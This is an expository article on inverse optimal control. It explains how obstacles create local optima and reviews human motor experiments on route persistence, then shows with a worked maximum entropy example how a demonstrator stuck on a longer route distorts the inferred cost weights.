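# Demonstrators in local optima and how inverse optimal control misreads their costs

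## Inferring a cost from movement, and why obstacles create local optima

Inverse optimal control is the problem of observing how a person or machine moves and working out which cost the movement keeps low. In ordinary optimal control, an engineer writes down a cost, such as time plus effort, and a computer finds the movement that minimizes it. Researchers use the inverse version to model how people move, predict what they will do next, and transfer skills to robots. Many call it inverse reinforcement learning and use a reward, which is the cost with its sign flipped.

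Most methods assume that the demonstrator, the person or machine whose movements the observer records, is doing about as well as possible. Suppose someone reaches across a table for a cup, with a vase in the way. The path to the left of the vase is shorter, but she moves smoothly round the right, taking the most efficient path on that side. What can an observer conclude about her cost?

Perhaps length matters little to her. Perhaps the right side has some other advantage. The walkers in *Target position and avoidance margin effects on path planning in obstacle avoidance* took the longer way round an obstacle when the shorter side left only a narrow gap, and the study suggests this is because a narrow gap requires more gait adjustments. Or her cost may be what the observer would have guessed, including length, and she never found the better path. Warburton, Brookes and colleagues (2024) observed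 in *Getting stuck in a rut as an emergent feature* that people sometimes keep to the longer side of an obstacle. These explanations all fit the same movement but imply different costs.

### Trajectories, features and costs

A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one movement. For the reach, that means the position and velocity of the arm at every moment, together with the forces that drive it. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory, such as its length or its distance from the vase. The cost is usually a weighted sum of features:

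cost = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

In *Motion Planning around Obstacles with Convex Optimization*, Marcucci, Petersen and colleagues (2022) plan robot motions with a cost of this kind. The cost's features are the trajectory's duration, its length and an energy term that grows with the square of the speed, and the user sets the three weights. In the inverse problem, the observer has to recover the weights. The classical procedure uses nested loops: the observer guesses the weights, computes the best trajectory under them, measures how far it lies from the recorded one, then adjusts the weights and repeats. Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) use this procedure as their baseline on recordings of human arm movements in *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach*.

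The features need not be geometric. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and described each trip by 22 counts, including the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. The cost they fitted to the drivers was expressed in seconds and included a fixed 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which penalizes routes made up of many short roads.

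A single best trajectory never fully determines the weights. As Ziebart and colleagues point out, setting every weight to zero makes any behaviour optimal. Doubling all the weights also leaves the best trajectory unchanged, because it doubles the cost of every trajectory and preserves their ranking. Dahmani and colleagues deal with this by fixing the overall size of the weights in advance. The size is meaningful only when the observer also models how far a demonstrator strays from the best trajectory, as in the maximum entropy model described later.

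### One best path on each side

A trajectory is a global optimum if no other trajectory has a lower cost. It is a local optimum if no small change would lower its cost, although a very different trajectory might. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, give the example of a skilled driver who executes every turn perfectly but takes a poor route to the destination. This driver could improve only by taking different roads, not by adjusting the steering.

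The reach around the right of the vase has the same character. If a string runs from hand to cup past the right side of the vase, pulling it tight shortens it until it lies against the vase, and pulling harder won't shorten it further. A string on the other side would be shorter, but the taut string can't get there without passing through the vase.

The vase makes the problem nonconvex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside the set, and a cost is convex if the cost of a blend of two trajectories is never more than the same blend of their costs. When the set of permissible trajectories and the cost are both convex, every local optimum is also global. If a lower-cost trajectory existed, however far away, we could blend a little of it into the current one, say 1 part to 99. The blend would be permissible because the set is convex, and it would have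 a lower cost than the current trajectory because the cost is convex. A small change would therefore lower the cost, so the current trajectory could not be a local optimum.

With the vase on the table, the argument fails at the blending step, because averaging a path round the left and a path round the right, point by point, can produce a path that runs straight through the vase. If the right-hand path already touches the vase, even the 99-to-1 blend pushes it into the vase. If the cost merely penalizes closeness to the vase and does not forbid contact, the blend is allowed but raises the cost, which keeps rising as the path moves over the vase and falls again only on the far side. Either way, each side of the vase has its own local optimum. Path length by itself is a convex cost, so in this example the vase alone creates the separate optima.

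Roboticists have long known about this problem. Marcucci and colleagues call obstacles the source of many textbook examples of problematic nonconvexity in trajectory planning. In *Using Graphs of Convex Sets to Guide Nonconvex Trajectory Optimization*, von Wrangel and Tedrake count the choice between passing an obstacle on the left or the right as a fundamental nonconvexity. They distinguish it from milder nonconvexities, which add no new local optima and come in part from the terms that keep a motion smooth.

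A route is a set of trajectories that can be deformed into one another without crossing an obstacle. Mathematicians call this a homotopy class. Formally, two trajectories with the same start and end belong to one class if a continuous family of collision-free trajectories, all sharing those endpoints, connects them. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition for robots moving among pedestrians. One vase gives two routes, one on each side, if we ignore paths that loop around it. In the plane, M obstacles can give as many as 2 to the power M routes, so a room with ten obstacles may have 1,024.

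A single route can contain several local optima or none. De Groot and colleagues note that the robot's dynamics or other terms in the cost may create extra optima within a route. In one of their demonstrations, the robot had to pass a stationary obstacle while staying near a reference path that ran off to one side, and the planner started once from each side of the obstacle. With a low weight on staying near the reference path, the planner returned two different trajectories. When they raised the weight from 0.01 to 0.3, both starts led to trajectories on the same side. The end of the trajectory was free to move, so it could slide round the obstacle and pull the rest along. A reach toward a cup has a fixed end, so it can't shift sides in this way, but the weights still help determine whether the longer side has a locally optimal path.

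### Why a search can stop on the wrong side

Trajectory optimizers mostly use gradient descent or a related method. They start from an initial guess and repeatedly make small changes that lower the cost, stopping when no small change helps. The result is by definition a local optimum, and the optimizer stops without checking whether a path on the other side of the vase has a lower cost. It will normally find the best path on whichever side the initial guess passes. De Groot and colleagues note that the solver returns one of possibly many locally optimal trajectories, and that the initial guess determines which. The survey *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) still lists this dependence among the main weaknesses of optimization-based planners for robot arms.

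Charbonneau, Pascoa and Begon (2023), in *Warm-starting multi-start procedure using penalties instead of constraints*, measured how often a solver missed the best solutions when obstacles were present. The task was to swing a pendulum from hanging to upright by pushing the cart that carried it, while keeping a point on the pendulum clear of four spheres. The cost combined the duration of the movement with the force on the cart. They first ran the solver from 100 random guesses, with the spheres as hard constraints. It converged in 93% of the runs, but of the four lowest-cost families of solutions that the study found by any method, these runs reached only the fourth-best. The researchers then added a first round in which the solver could pass through the spheres for a penalty, and used the result as the starting guess for a second round with the hard constraints restored. This procedure reached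 all four families, and 89% of the converged runs ended in one of them, compared with 19% before. Convergence is therefore no evidence that a solver has found the best trajectory, and even a large number of random starts can miss it.

The better path can still be found. *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) notes that nothing in the planning problem confines a trajectory to one route, and attributes the local optimum to the limits of gradient-based optimization. Other methods search across routes. Marcucci and colleagues divide the free space into convex regions and treat the order in which a trajectory visits them as a path through a graph. They usually obtain a globally optimal trajectory for the problems they consider. In *ADMM-based Continuous Trajectory Optimization in Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026), Pries, Arrizabalaga and colleagues alternate between adjusting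 the choice of regions and the shape of the curve, so an early choice of one side can still change.

A locally optimal movement gives an observer information about both the cost and the search that produced the movement. For example, a demonstrator that starts with a path to the right of an obstacle and shortens it through small improvements will end up with the shortest path on the right, whether or not there is a shorter one on the left.

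### The maximum entropy model

Real movements are never perfectly optimal, even locally. Hands tremble and sensors err. An observer therefore needs a model that assigns some probability to imperfect trajectories, and the usual choice is the maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues. They begin with a requirement: averaged over the model's distribution of trajectories, each feature should have the same value as in the demonstrations. Many distributions satisfy it. From these they choose the one with the greatest entropy, which is to say the one that adds no preference among trajectories beyond what the requirement forces. The result has a simple form. In terms of cost it is

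P(trajectory) = exp(−cost) / Z

In this model, two trajectories of equal cost are equally probable, and each additional unit of cost divides the probability by e, about 2.7. Behaviour is therefore nearly deterministic when the alternatives differ greatly in cost, and close to a random pick when their costs are similar.

The denominator Z, the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the sum of exp(−cost) over every trajectory the demonstrator could have followed. For continuous movements the sum becomes an integral, which *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) defines over all trajectories consistent with the dynamics of the environment. These include clumsy versions of the observed path and all trajectories along other routes.

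Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the consequence with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first step. Their maximum entropy model gives each path a probability of one third, because it compares whole trajectories by cost alone. A rival model that assigns probabilities one decision at a time divides them evenly at each fork, so it gives 50% to the path that stands alone and 25% to each of the others. The maximum entropy formula does not include how a demonstrator might have found a trajectory, or whether any series of small improvements could lead to it.

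Z is also hard to compute. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies it as the main computational challenge of the approach when the space of movements is large or continuous, so practical methods approximate it.

### The two-route example

A stripped-down version of the vase keeps everything that matters and allows exact calculation. There are two routes. The best path on the short route has length 1.0, and the best path on the long route has length 1.4. Within either route a trajectory can deviate from the best path by an amount x, positive or negative, and deviating adds x²/2 to its effective length. The cost has a single weight, w:

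cost = w × (length + x²/2)

where length means 1.0 or 1.4 according to the route. The demonstrator's true w is 10. It takes the long route.

In the example, each route has one local optimum, at x = 0, where the cost is 10 on the short route and 14 on the long one. The number x represents all the small changes that can be made to a trajectory. Changing x cannot turn a long trajectory into a short one, just as no small change can take the reaching hand through the vase.

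Under the maximum entropy model, the deviations within a route follow a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1/w. For w = 10 that is a variance of 0.1, or a typical deviation of about 0.32. Adding up exp(−cost) over all deviations on both routes gives

Z = √(2π/w) × (exp(−w) + exp(−1.4w))

The square root comes from the bell curve and is the same for both routes, so it cancels when one asks how probable a route is:

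P(long route) = exp(−14) / (exp(−10) + exp(−14)) = 1 / (1 + exp(4)) ≈ 0.018

With the true weight, the model gives the long route a probability of 1.8%. Two independent demonstrations would both take it with a probability of roughly 0.03%.

The weight w sets both how tightly trajectories cluster around the best path of their route, through the variance 1/w, and how strongly the model favours the short route, through the odds exp(0.4w). A demonstrator that settles on the long route and then moves with a variance of 0.1 has exactly the variance expected at w = 10, but at that weight the model favours the short route by about 55 to 1. An observer who does not know w must infer it from the movement, and the estimate depends on whether the likelihood, the probability of the observed movement as a function of w, covers both routes or only the neighbourhood of the one the demonstrator took.

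## What counts as being trapped, and whether people are

The demonstrator in the two-route example pays 14 for the long route when the short one would cost it 10. It is a trapped demonstrator: it follows a local optimum although its own cost is lower on another route. The example makes this true by stating the cost in advance. An observer who wants to call a real person trapped has to show that

- her path is about as good as any on its own route,
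- some path on another route costs less, and
- the cost behind both comparisons comes from somewhere other than her choice of route.

The requirement of an independent cost is easy to skip, but without one, an observer's assumptions decide whether people look trapped. An observer who assumes that people minimize length will see everyone on a longer path as trapped. Another, who assumes that people always find the best route, will search for a cost under which the longer path is best, and such a cost nearly always exists. De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2012), in *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal*, describe the same difficulty for muscles, where, as long as the exact cost is unknown, it is hard to say whether a natural pattern of muscle activity is optimal or just a good-enough local minimum that the person has learned to use.

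An independent cost can come from measured energy use, from other choices the person makes, or from payments that the experimenter sets.

### Slips, and costs the observer left out

People can also take the higher-cost route by accident. In the two-route example, such slips make up 1.8% of movements. A demonstrator that slips will probably take the short route next time, whereas a trapped one takes the long route again, so a single movement isn't enough to tell the two apart.

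A cost that the observer has left out is harder to deal with, because it also produces the same route every time. Suppose the short side of the vase carries a penalty of 5 that the observer doesn't know about. The short route then costs 15, so a demonstrator that takes the long route, which costs 14, has a route preference and has made the right choice.

Path length is the obvious cost to assume, but it omits much of what makes a movement costly. *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* applied inverse optimal control to arm movements and found that the best-fitting cost was mostly a mixture of mechanical energy (about 40% of the total) and smoothness of joint motion (about 35%). Morel, Ulbrich and Gail (2017), in *What makes a reach movement effortful?*, measured effort without relying on a model of movement. They asked people to choose repeatedly between two arm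 movements that differed in length or duration and in the force resisting them, and looked for pairs that people treated as equally hard. Cos (2017), in *Perceived effort for motor control and decision-making*, explains that a longer path felt no harder if it took the same time, while a longer-lasting movement felt harder whatever its length. The finding covers only movements against resistance, and Cos leaves open whether it extends to others. If it does, a person who moves faster to cover a longer path in the same time may feel no extra effort.

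### Keeping to the same side of an obstacle

The most direct evidence on route choice comes from Warburton and colleagues. In their main experiment, 152 people used a stylus to move a cursor 14 cm up a tablet screen, from a start point to a checkpoint. A rectangle 3 cm wide stood halfway between the two. Participants had up to two seconds to set off and then half a second to reach the checkpoint. Hitting the rectangle ended the trial as a failure. They also had to remember a colour that told them which of three targets to go to afterwards.

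The rectangle moved between trials among 29 positions, from 34.2 mm left of centre to 34.2 mm right of it. In one block of trials it moved step by step from left to right, in another from right to left, and in a third it jumped at random. Each person did all three blocks in a shuffled order.

When the rectangle starts at the far left, the route around its right side is shorter. That route gets longer as the rectangle moves right with each trial, and becomes the longer of the two once the rectangle passes the centre. Someone who always took the shorter route would switch sides at the centre. Participants tended to keep going right for some time after that, and in the block where the rectangle moved the other way, they tended to keep going left. Psychologists call this persistence hysteresis.

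The researchers measured it at the central position, where the two sides are equally long, using log odds (the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of going right and the probability of going left). Compared with the random block, the log odds of going right were 2.52 higher when the rectangle had been moving rightwards and 2.18 lower when it had been moving leftwards. The difference of 4.70 means the odds of going right were about 110 times as high after rightward movement as after leftward movement. If people in the random block went right half the time at the centre, they would go right about 93% of the time after rightward movement and 10% of the time after leftward movement.

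No fixed property of the screen or the arm can explain that difference, because the rectangle was in the same place both times. Being right-handed, for example, might make one side easier, but it would do so in both sequences.

The effect also appeared in the random block, where having gone right rather than left on the previous trial raised the log odds of going right by 1.51. One person's successive movements are therefore not independent, so an observer can't treat ten movements in a row to the same side as ten separate pieces of evidence about her cost.

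### How much longer a path people will accept

At the central position neither side is longer, so the log odds there measure how strongly people persist but not what they will pay to do so. For that we need the model that Warburton and colleagues fitted. It gives each side of the obstacle a value,

value = 39.26 / L + 2.69 × b

where L is the length of the path on that side, as a multiple of the 14 cm straight line, and b is a bias between 0 and 1 that grows with recent use. The fitted number 39.26 is the cost scale and 2.69 is the bias scale. After each successful trial, the bias of the side just used moves 32% of the way towards 1 and the bias of the other side moves 32% of the way towards 0. After a failure both move towards 0. The values set the probabilities of the two sides by the maximum entropy rule, with value in place of minus the cost.

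Take someone who has gone right so many times that b is 1 on the right and 0 on the left. Suppose the left side is now completely clear, so that L = 1 there. She is equally likely to go either way when the extra length on the right exactly offsets the bias:

39.26 × (1 − 1/L) = 2.69

This gives 1/L = 0.931 and L ≈ 1.07, so a full bias offsets only about 7% of extra path length. On the curved paths that the model assumes, the extra length reaches 7% when the rectangle is roughly a centimetre past the centre, about four trials after the other side becomes shorter. From then on, the model predicts that she will switch more often than stay.

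The bias is small compared with the difference in length in the two-route example, where the long route is 40% longer. If we extrapolate the fitted model to that case, the difference in length adds 39.26 × (1 − 1/1.4) ≈ 11.2 in favour of the short route, while the full bias adds only 2.69 in favour of the long one, which leaves the long route with a probability of about 1 in 5,000. A demonstrator that stays on the long route needs some stronger reason than the memory Warburton and colleagues measured, such as never having found the short one.

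The model's predictions agree reasonably well with the raw choices. With full biases, it predicts a difference of 2 × 2.69 = 5.38 between the two sequences at the centre. The observed difference is a little lower, at 4.70, as expected if failures reduce the bias. For the random block, the model predicts that one step of learning in either direction has an effect of 2 × 0.32 × 2.69 ≈ 1.7, and the observed effect is 1.51. The researchers fitted the model to these same choices, so the agreement is not an independent test of the model.

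### What happens when people have to wait

In a second experiment, Warburton and colleagues showed 20 new participants the obstacle but made them wait 1.5 seconds before moving. The difference between the two sequences fell from 4.70 to 0.89. In the fitted model, the cost scale hardly changed, at 41.96, while the bias scale dropped to 1.09, so it could offset only a path less than 3% longer. In a third experiment, also with 20 people, only one target appeared at the end, so nobody had to pick out the remembered colour. The difference was 3.54, and the bias could offset a path about 5% longer.

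People who had time to think cared about length as much as before and about their previous choice much less. If they had valued the familiar side for itself, a short wait shouldn't have made it so much less attractive. The result fits better with a search that time pressure cuts short. Reaction times also fit this explanation. In the main experiment, people set off about 30 ms sooner in the ordered sequences than in the random block, and this difference disappeared with the enforced wait.

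The case that these people are trapped is good but incomplete. The researchers assumed that length was the cost and did not measure it separately, though they argue that most plausible alternatives rise and fall with length. They also did not check whether each path was the best on its side. They interpret the bias as an estimate that a movement that has just succeeded will succeed again. According to earlier work they cite, people's reaches vary less when they repeat the same target. If repeating a movement really is safer, some of the persistence is sensible, and a cost based only on path length leaves out the reason for it.

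Many researchers prefer a different explanation, in which people save mental effort by modifying their last plan instead of making a new one. *Which factors influence plan reuse in a sequential posture selection task?* applies this view to tasks such as opening a column of drawers, where the hand's posture at the middle drawers depends on whether the person started at the top or the bottom. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* considers an alternative in which the brain merely strengthens an association each time it repeats an action, and the apparent weighing of costs and benefits is a by-product. Waiting would also weaken persistence if people are reusing plans, because it gives them time to make a new one.

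A person who stays on the longer side to avoid replanning counts as trapped for the purposes of inverse optimal control, although one could say that she is minimizing her total cost and isn't trapped. The disagreement is partly about what "cost" covers. The effort of replanning depends on what the person did last time, so it can differ between two identical trajectories. It is therefore not a feature of the trajectory and doesn't belong in the cost that inverse optimal control infers. An observer who tries to explain the longer side through length, energy or clearance will get those weights wrong.

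### The tense wrist and the relaxed wrist

Ganesh, Haruno and colleagues (2010) come closer to meeting all the requirements in *Motor Memory and Local Minimization of Error and Effort, Not Global Optimization*. They built a task with two separate solutions and gave one a clearly higher cost.

A motor shook each participant's wrist between 4 and 6.5 times a second, and the participant had to keep the shaking within 3 degrees. The only way to do this was to tense or relax the muscles on both sides of the wrist together, which is called co-activation. Electrodes measured the tension, and, without the participants knowing, a computer used the reading to set the size of the shaking. The researchers programmed it to keep the shaking within 3 degrees at a low range of tension and at a high range, but to exceed 3 degrees in between. That middle range corresponds to the vase, because a person can't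 get from the tense solution to the relaxed one by small changes without first doing worse.

Each trial lasted 110 seconds. In free trials people did as they liked. In forced trials a display showed them their tension for the first five seconds, and they had to hold it at 30% or 70% of their maximum. Then the display disappeared and they carried on freely. Five people alternated between sets of three free and three forced trials. In every free set they stayed in the tension range set by the preceding forced trials. People who had already done the task relaxed went on doing it tense, with their tension higher by about 40% of their maximum.

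The ranking of the two solutions does not depend on the weights an observer chooses. The researchers made the size of the shaking similar in both ranges, so any cost that increases with error and with effort is higher in the tense range. They also made the two ranges about equally wide, so that neither offered a larger margin of safety.

People in the tense range still reduced their effort by letting their tension drift down during the trial, although keeping it steady would also have satisfied the task. Ganesh and colleagues studied this more closely in ten further people, for whom the gap between the ranges narrowed during a trial. After the first 30 seconds, tension fell by an average of 0.252% of maximum per second. A fall of 0.118% per second would have kept the shaking constant, so people accepted slightly more shaking in return for less effort. A trapped demonstrator would be expected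 to behave this way, continuing to make small improvements without making the large one.

These ten people also showed how strong the memory was. When forced to start in an unfamiliar range, many crossed back to their old one as the gap narrowed, and repeated the crossing at about the same moment in the free trials that followed, even though crossing increased the error. They were unaware of doing this, and eight of the ten reported no strategy beyond keeping the wrist inside the target.

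A preference for the tense wrist would be an odd explanation, since the same people stayed relaxed after forced trials that started them relaxed. Saving on planning is not a very convincing explanation either, because the extra tension persists throughout a trial of almost two minutes. The main doubt is how well the finding generalizes. The wrist was essentially held in one posture, and Ganesh and colleagues say it is not clear how the effect carries over to tasks where the limb moves. They also followed people for about an hour, not several days. For a longer timescale, they offer what they call a crude example from athletics. High jumpers refined the straddle technique for years, until Dick Fosbury went over the bar backwards in the 1960s, which takes less effort.

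### Habits that small changes would improve

Costly behaviour can persist without any local optimum. De Rugy and colleagues had people push against a fixed handle with the wrist to move a cursor to 16 targets. They then drove the cursor from the electrical activity of five wrist muscles instead of the measured force, so they could change each muscle's effect on the cursor. For six people, they disconnected one extensor muscle, which could still contract but no longer moved the cursor.

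The response requiring the least effort would have been to stop using that muscle and work its neighbours harder. Instead, people kept their usual pattern of muscle activity and scaled all of it up to reach the targets. The muscle's activity rose to 2.87 times its earlier level and had not come down after 768 trials, or about an hour and a half. People also kept using a muscle after the researchers made its effect on the cursor erratic, and they kept their habitual patterns after the researchers physically weakened a muscle by stimulating it while stretching it.

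These people were not trapped in the sense that matters for inverse optimal control. The more they relaxed the disconnected muscle, the more effort they would have saved, with no change on the screen, so they could have reached the less effortful pattern without passing through a worse one. Their demonstrations are therefore not locally optimal for a cost that includes effort, and an observer who assumes local optimality will also misread them. Ganesh and colleagues found that people reduced needless tension within minutes, whereas de Rugy and colleagues found that people failed to do so in over an hour. This may be because Ganesh's participants could relax all the muscles together, while de Rugy's had to single one out.

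### What practice can correct

The strongest evidence that people do reoptimize comes from *Motor Adaptation as a Process of Reoptimization* (Izawa, Rane and colleagues, 2008). Participants reached for a target while holding a robot arm that pushed the hand sideways, harder the faster it moved. Under this push, their usual straight path no longer takes the least force, even if they learn to cancel the push. A person can instead lean into the push early on, while the hand is still slow, and let the robot bring the hand back towards the target. In the researchers' simulation, this curved path took about 16% less total force than the straight one.

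Over three days and about 2,400 reaches, people's paths moved towards the predicted curve. When the strength of the push varied unpredictably between reaches, leaning into it became a worse strategy, and people did it less, again as the theory predicted.

*Optimal control of reaching includes kinematic constraints* (2013) reports the opposite result. A robot pushed people's hands off course and then back towards the target, so they could have saved effort by leaving the straight line, but they straightened their paths anyway. This could be a failure to optimize or evidence that people value a straight path, and the study's title reflects the second interpretation.

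Even complete reoptimization is not evidence against trapping. A straight path can turn into Izawa's curved one through a series of small changes, with no obstacle in the way, and each change saves a little force. A demonstrator that can only make small improvements would therefore get there too. Ganesh and colleagues point out more generally that standard reaching and force-field experiments have a single best solution, so they cannot show what people do when there are several. Practice makes it more likely that a person's path is the best on its route, but this leaves open whether practice also gets her onto the best route.

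### When the longer way is cheaper

An arm is steadier in some directions than in others, and this affects how people reach around obstacles. Sabes and Jordan (1997), in *Obstacle Avoidance and a Perturbation Sensitivity Model for Motor Planning*, had people reach around the tip of an obstacle, and from trial to trial they rotated the start, the target and the obstacle together about that tip. The paths changed shape, whereas they would have simply rotated with the display if people planned by what they saw. The best-fitting model used the arm's inertia, and in it people plan to pass closest to the obstacle where an accidental push would move the hand least.

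A later experiment in three dimensions, reported in *The Role of Inertial Sensitivity in Motor Planning* (1998), supports a mechanical origin for the preference. The points where the hand came closest to the obstacle clustered around a preferred axis, and the axes for the left and right arms were mirror images of each other. If the preference came from vision, there would be no reason for it to flip with the arm.

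Hamilton and Wolpert (2002), in *Controlling the Statistics of Action*, reproduced the skewed paths from a different cost. In their model, the noise in commands to the muscles grows with the size of the command. They computed the path that lands most accurately on the target while keeping the risk of a collision below a fixed limit, such as 2.3% at any moment. The computed paths were skewed much like the real ones. An observer who knew only the paths' lengths would have judged the symmetrical path better, which is wrong under either cost.

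These experiments concern the shape of a path on one side of an obstacle, not the choice of side. But a cost that depends on the arm's inertia or on noise will seldom be equal for both sides. The experiments that Cos reviews found that people choosing between two reaches took account of how hard it is to move the arm in each direction, as well as the distance. So a person who reaches round the longer side of the vase may well be taking the lower-cost route, and an observer can't show otherwise from path length alone.

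One way around this problem is to pay people. In *Speeded Reaching Movements around Invisible Obstacles*, Hudson, Wolfe and Maloney (2012) rewarded participants for touching a target and fined them for touching a virtual obstacle in between, so each outcome had a known monetary value. The participants' reaches agreed well with those of an ideal planner that had the same motor noise and maximized its expected winnings. The target and obstacle changed position from trial to trial, so participants had little chance to settle into one way of reaching.

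### Walking

In walking, too, researchers can measure the cost independently, using the gases a walker breathes to calculate her energy use. They measure it at her preferred speed or step rate and then at higher and lower ones, usually for five minutes or more each. *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* (McAllister, Chen and Selinger, 2025) reviews decades of such experiments. On level ground, people's preferred speed, step rate and step width are all close to the values that minimize energy use.

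People also do well when choosing between two distinct options, walking and running. Walking uses less energy at low speeds and running uses less at high speeds, and near the crossover the combined energy curve is nonconvex. The most efficient way to cover a distance at an intermediate average speed is therefore to walk part of it and run the rest. In experiments, people given a distance and a time that required such a speed mixed walking and running. Their lifelong experience of both gaits presumably helps. On a treadmill that gradually speeds up, people start running about 5% too early, but this uses only 1% or 2% more energy and does not happen over ground.

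The latest study of persistence in whole-body movement, Schütz's (2026) *Inverse hysteresis effects in a real and virtual environment*, found the reverse of what happens with the hand. In it, 27 people walked between two poles set 35 to 75 cm apart, going straight through wide gaps and turning their bodies for narrow ones. Persistence would have kept those who met progressively narrower gaps walking straight for longer than those who met progressively wider ones, but they started turning sooner. Another 21 people did the same in virtual reality. Schütz suggests that repetition may suppress a movement plan when the mechanical cost is high, an effect that researchers had previously described only in perception. The participants were choosing a posture rather than a side, but the result is a reason not to assume that everyone who repeats a task will get stuck in it.

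Measuring energy use does not always show whether a walker is trapped. McAllister and colleagues describe an experiment in which people walking downhill used less energy when the experimenter told them to walk in a relaxed way, which they had not done unprompted. A simulation of downhill walking indicated that the relaxed gait is also less stable, and the reviewers conclude that people prefer to spend the energy and stay steady. Judged on energy alone, these walkers would look trapped, like the people in the wrist experiment who needed a push to leave the tense solution.

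## How a global likelihood changes the cost to explain the route not taken

An observer who doesn't know that a demonstrator is trapped in a local optimum will often judge a candidate cost function by a global likelihood, whose partition function Z covers every trajectory on every route. This likelihood is high when the recorded movement has a low cost compared with everything else the demonstrator could have done. If there was a better route that nobody took, the observer can improve the fit by changing the cost function to make that route look less advantageous.

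### How the observer adjusts the weights

Ziebart and colleagues fit the maximum entropy model by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. When the cost is a weighted sum of features, the log likelihood per recorded trajectory is

L = −(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …) − log Z

where d₁ is the average of feature 1 across the demonstrations, d₂ the average of feature 2, and so on.

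The observer needs to know how L changes with each weight. Raising w₁ changes the first part of L at a rate of −d₁. It also changes Z, because each term exp(−cost) in the sum changes at a rate of −feature₁ × exp(−cost). To get the rate for log Z, we add up these changes and divide by Z. Since exp(−cost)/Z is the model's probability for a trajectory, the result is minus the average of feature 1 under the model. If we call that average m₁, the gradient is

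∂L/∂w₁ = m₁ − d₁

or the amount of the feature that the model expects minus the amount in the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues work with rewards, so their version has the opposite sign.

If people show less of a feature than the model predicts, the observer concludes that they dislike it more than he had assumed and raises its weight. If they show more of it, he lowers the weight. He stops when the observed and predicted amounts match for every feature. L is a concave function of the weights, so his search can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. The errors described below would remain even if he fitted the model perfectly.

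The problem comes from m₁, which is the feature's average over all routes, weighted by probability. When one route has a much lower cost than the rest, the model gives it nearly all the probability, so m₁ is close to the feature's value there even if nobody took that route. The gradient then mostly compares the route people took with one they didn't. The observer lowers the weights of features that are more plentiful on the route people took and raises the weights of those more plentiful on the other.

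### A trap that looks like indifference

The two-route example has a single feature, length + x²/2. A demonstrator with w = 10 who always takes the long route has an average length of 1.4 and an average x²/2 of 0.05, for a total of 1.45. At the correct weight, the short route has a probability of 98.2% under the model, so the expected total is only about 1.057. The gradient is 1.057 − 1.45 ≈ −0.39, so an observer who started from the correct weight would move away from it, towards a lower w.

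To find where he stops, we set the two amounts equal. For any w, the model expects an average x²/2 of 0.5/w and an average length of 1.4 minus 0.4 times the probability of the short route. Setting the total to 1.45 gives

0.5/w = 0.05 + 0.4 / (1 + exp(−0.4w))

which has the solution w ≈ 1.6. The observer concludes that the demonstrator cares about a sixth as much about effective length as it really does.

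If only some demonstrations take the long route, the error is smaller:

| Share on the long route | Fitted w | Share the fitted model predicts | Typical deviation the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 10 | 1.8% | 0.32 |
| 5% | 8.6 | 3% | 0.34 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 10% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 22% | 0.57 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 31% | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 35% | 0.79 |

The real demonstrator's typical deviation is 0.32 in every row. In the bottom row, the fitted model describes a demonstrator that wanders widely and takes the short route about two times in three, but the real one is precise and never takes it. The fitting procedure matches only the average feature value, which is 1.45 for both.

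Ziebart and colleagues point out that matching features guarantees that the learner performs as well as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator's actual weights. The guarantee holds here, since the careless model and the precise demonstrator incur the same average cost. But it covers only performance, and an observer needs the weights themselves to know what the demonstrator cares about.

Greater precision barely changes the estimate. If a demonstrator with a true w of 100, whose movements vary a tenth as much, always took the long route, the observer would estimate w at 1.8. The unexplained 0.4 of extra length is so much larger than the average deviation penalty that the observer learns almost nothing from how carefully the demonstrator moves.

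This depends on how much the observer can see within a route. The example allows only one kind of deviation, while a real trajectory can deviate in many ways. With 20 independent deviations, each as tightly controlled as x, the estimate would be about 7.3, because the evidence from within the route would outweigh the single choice between routes. An observer with detailed recordings may therefore get w roughly right, provided that the small deviations follow the model.

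An error in w alone also does limited harm. With only one feature, any positive weight ranks trajectories in the same order, so a robot that minimizes the fitted cost will still take the short route. The observer's predictions will be too spread out, and he will go wrong if he weighs effective length against another cost he already knows. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves something similar for maximum causal entropy, a version of the model that handles chance events. The inferred reward is still guaranteed to rank behaviour correctly if the observer is wrong about how random the demonstrator is, but this guarantee does not extend to any other kind of error. This randomness affects all choices alike, whereas a trapped demonstrator is precise within its route and does not respond to the difference between routes.

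### When the sign reverses

Even the sign of w can come out wrong if the observer considers too few alternatives. Suppose he lists only the best path on each route, with lengths 1.0 and 1.4. If 80% of demonstrations take the longer one, the model can match them only with w ≈ −3.5, which would mean the demonstrator prefers longer paths. In the full example, the small deviations rule this out, because a demonstrator that preferred longer paths would also prefer paths that wander.

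*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) found the same kind of reversal in a simulation. A simulated person had to cross a grid containing lava, with a cost for each unit of lava and for each step. She knew only two poor paths and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot watching her assumed that she had also considered some shorter paths with the same amount of lava, so it gave the most weight to rewards under which she disliked lava but enjoyed extra steps.

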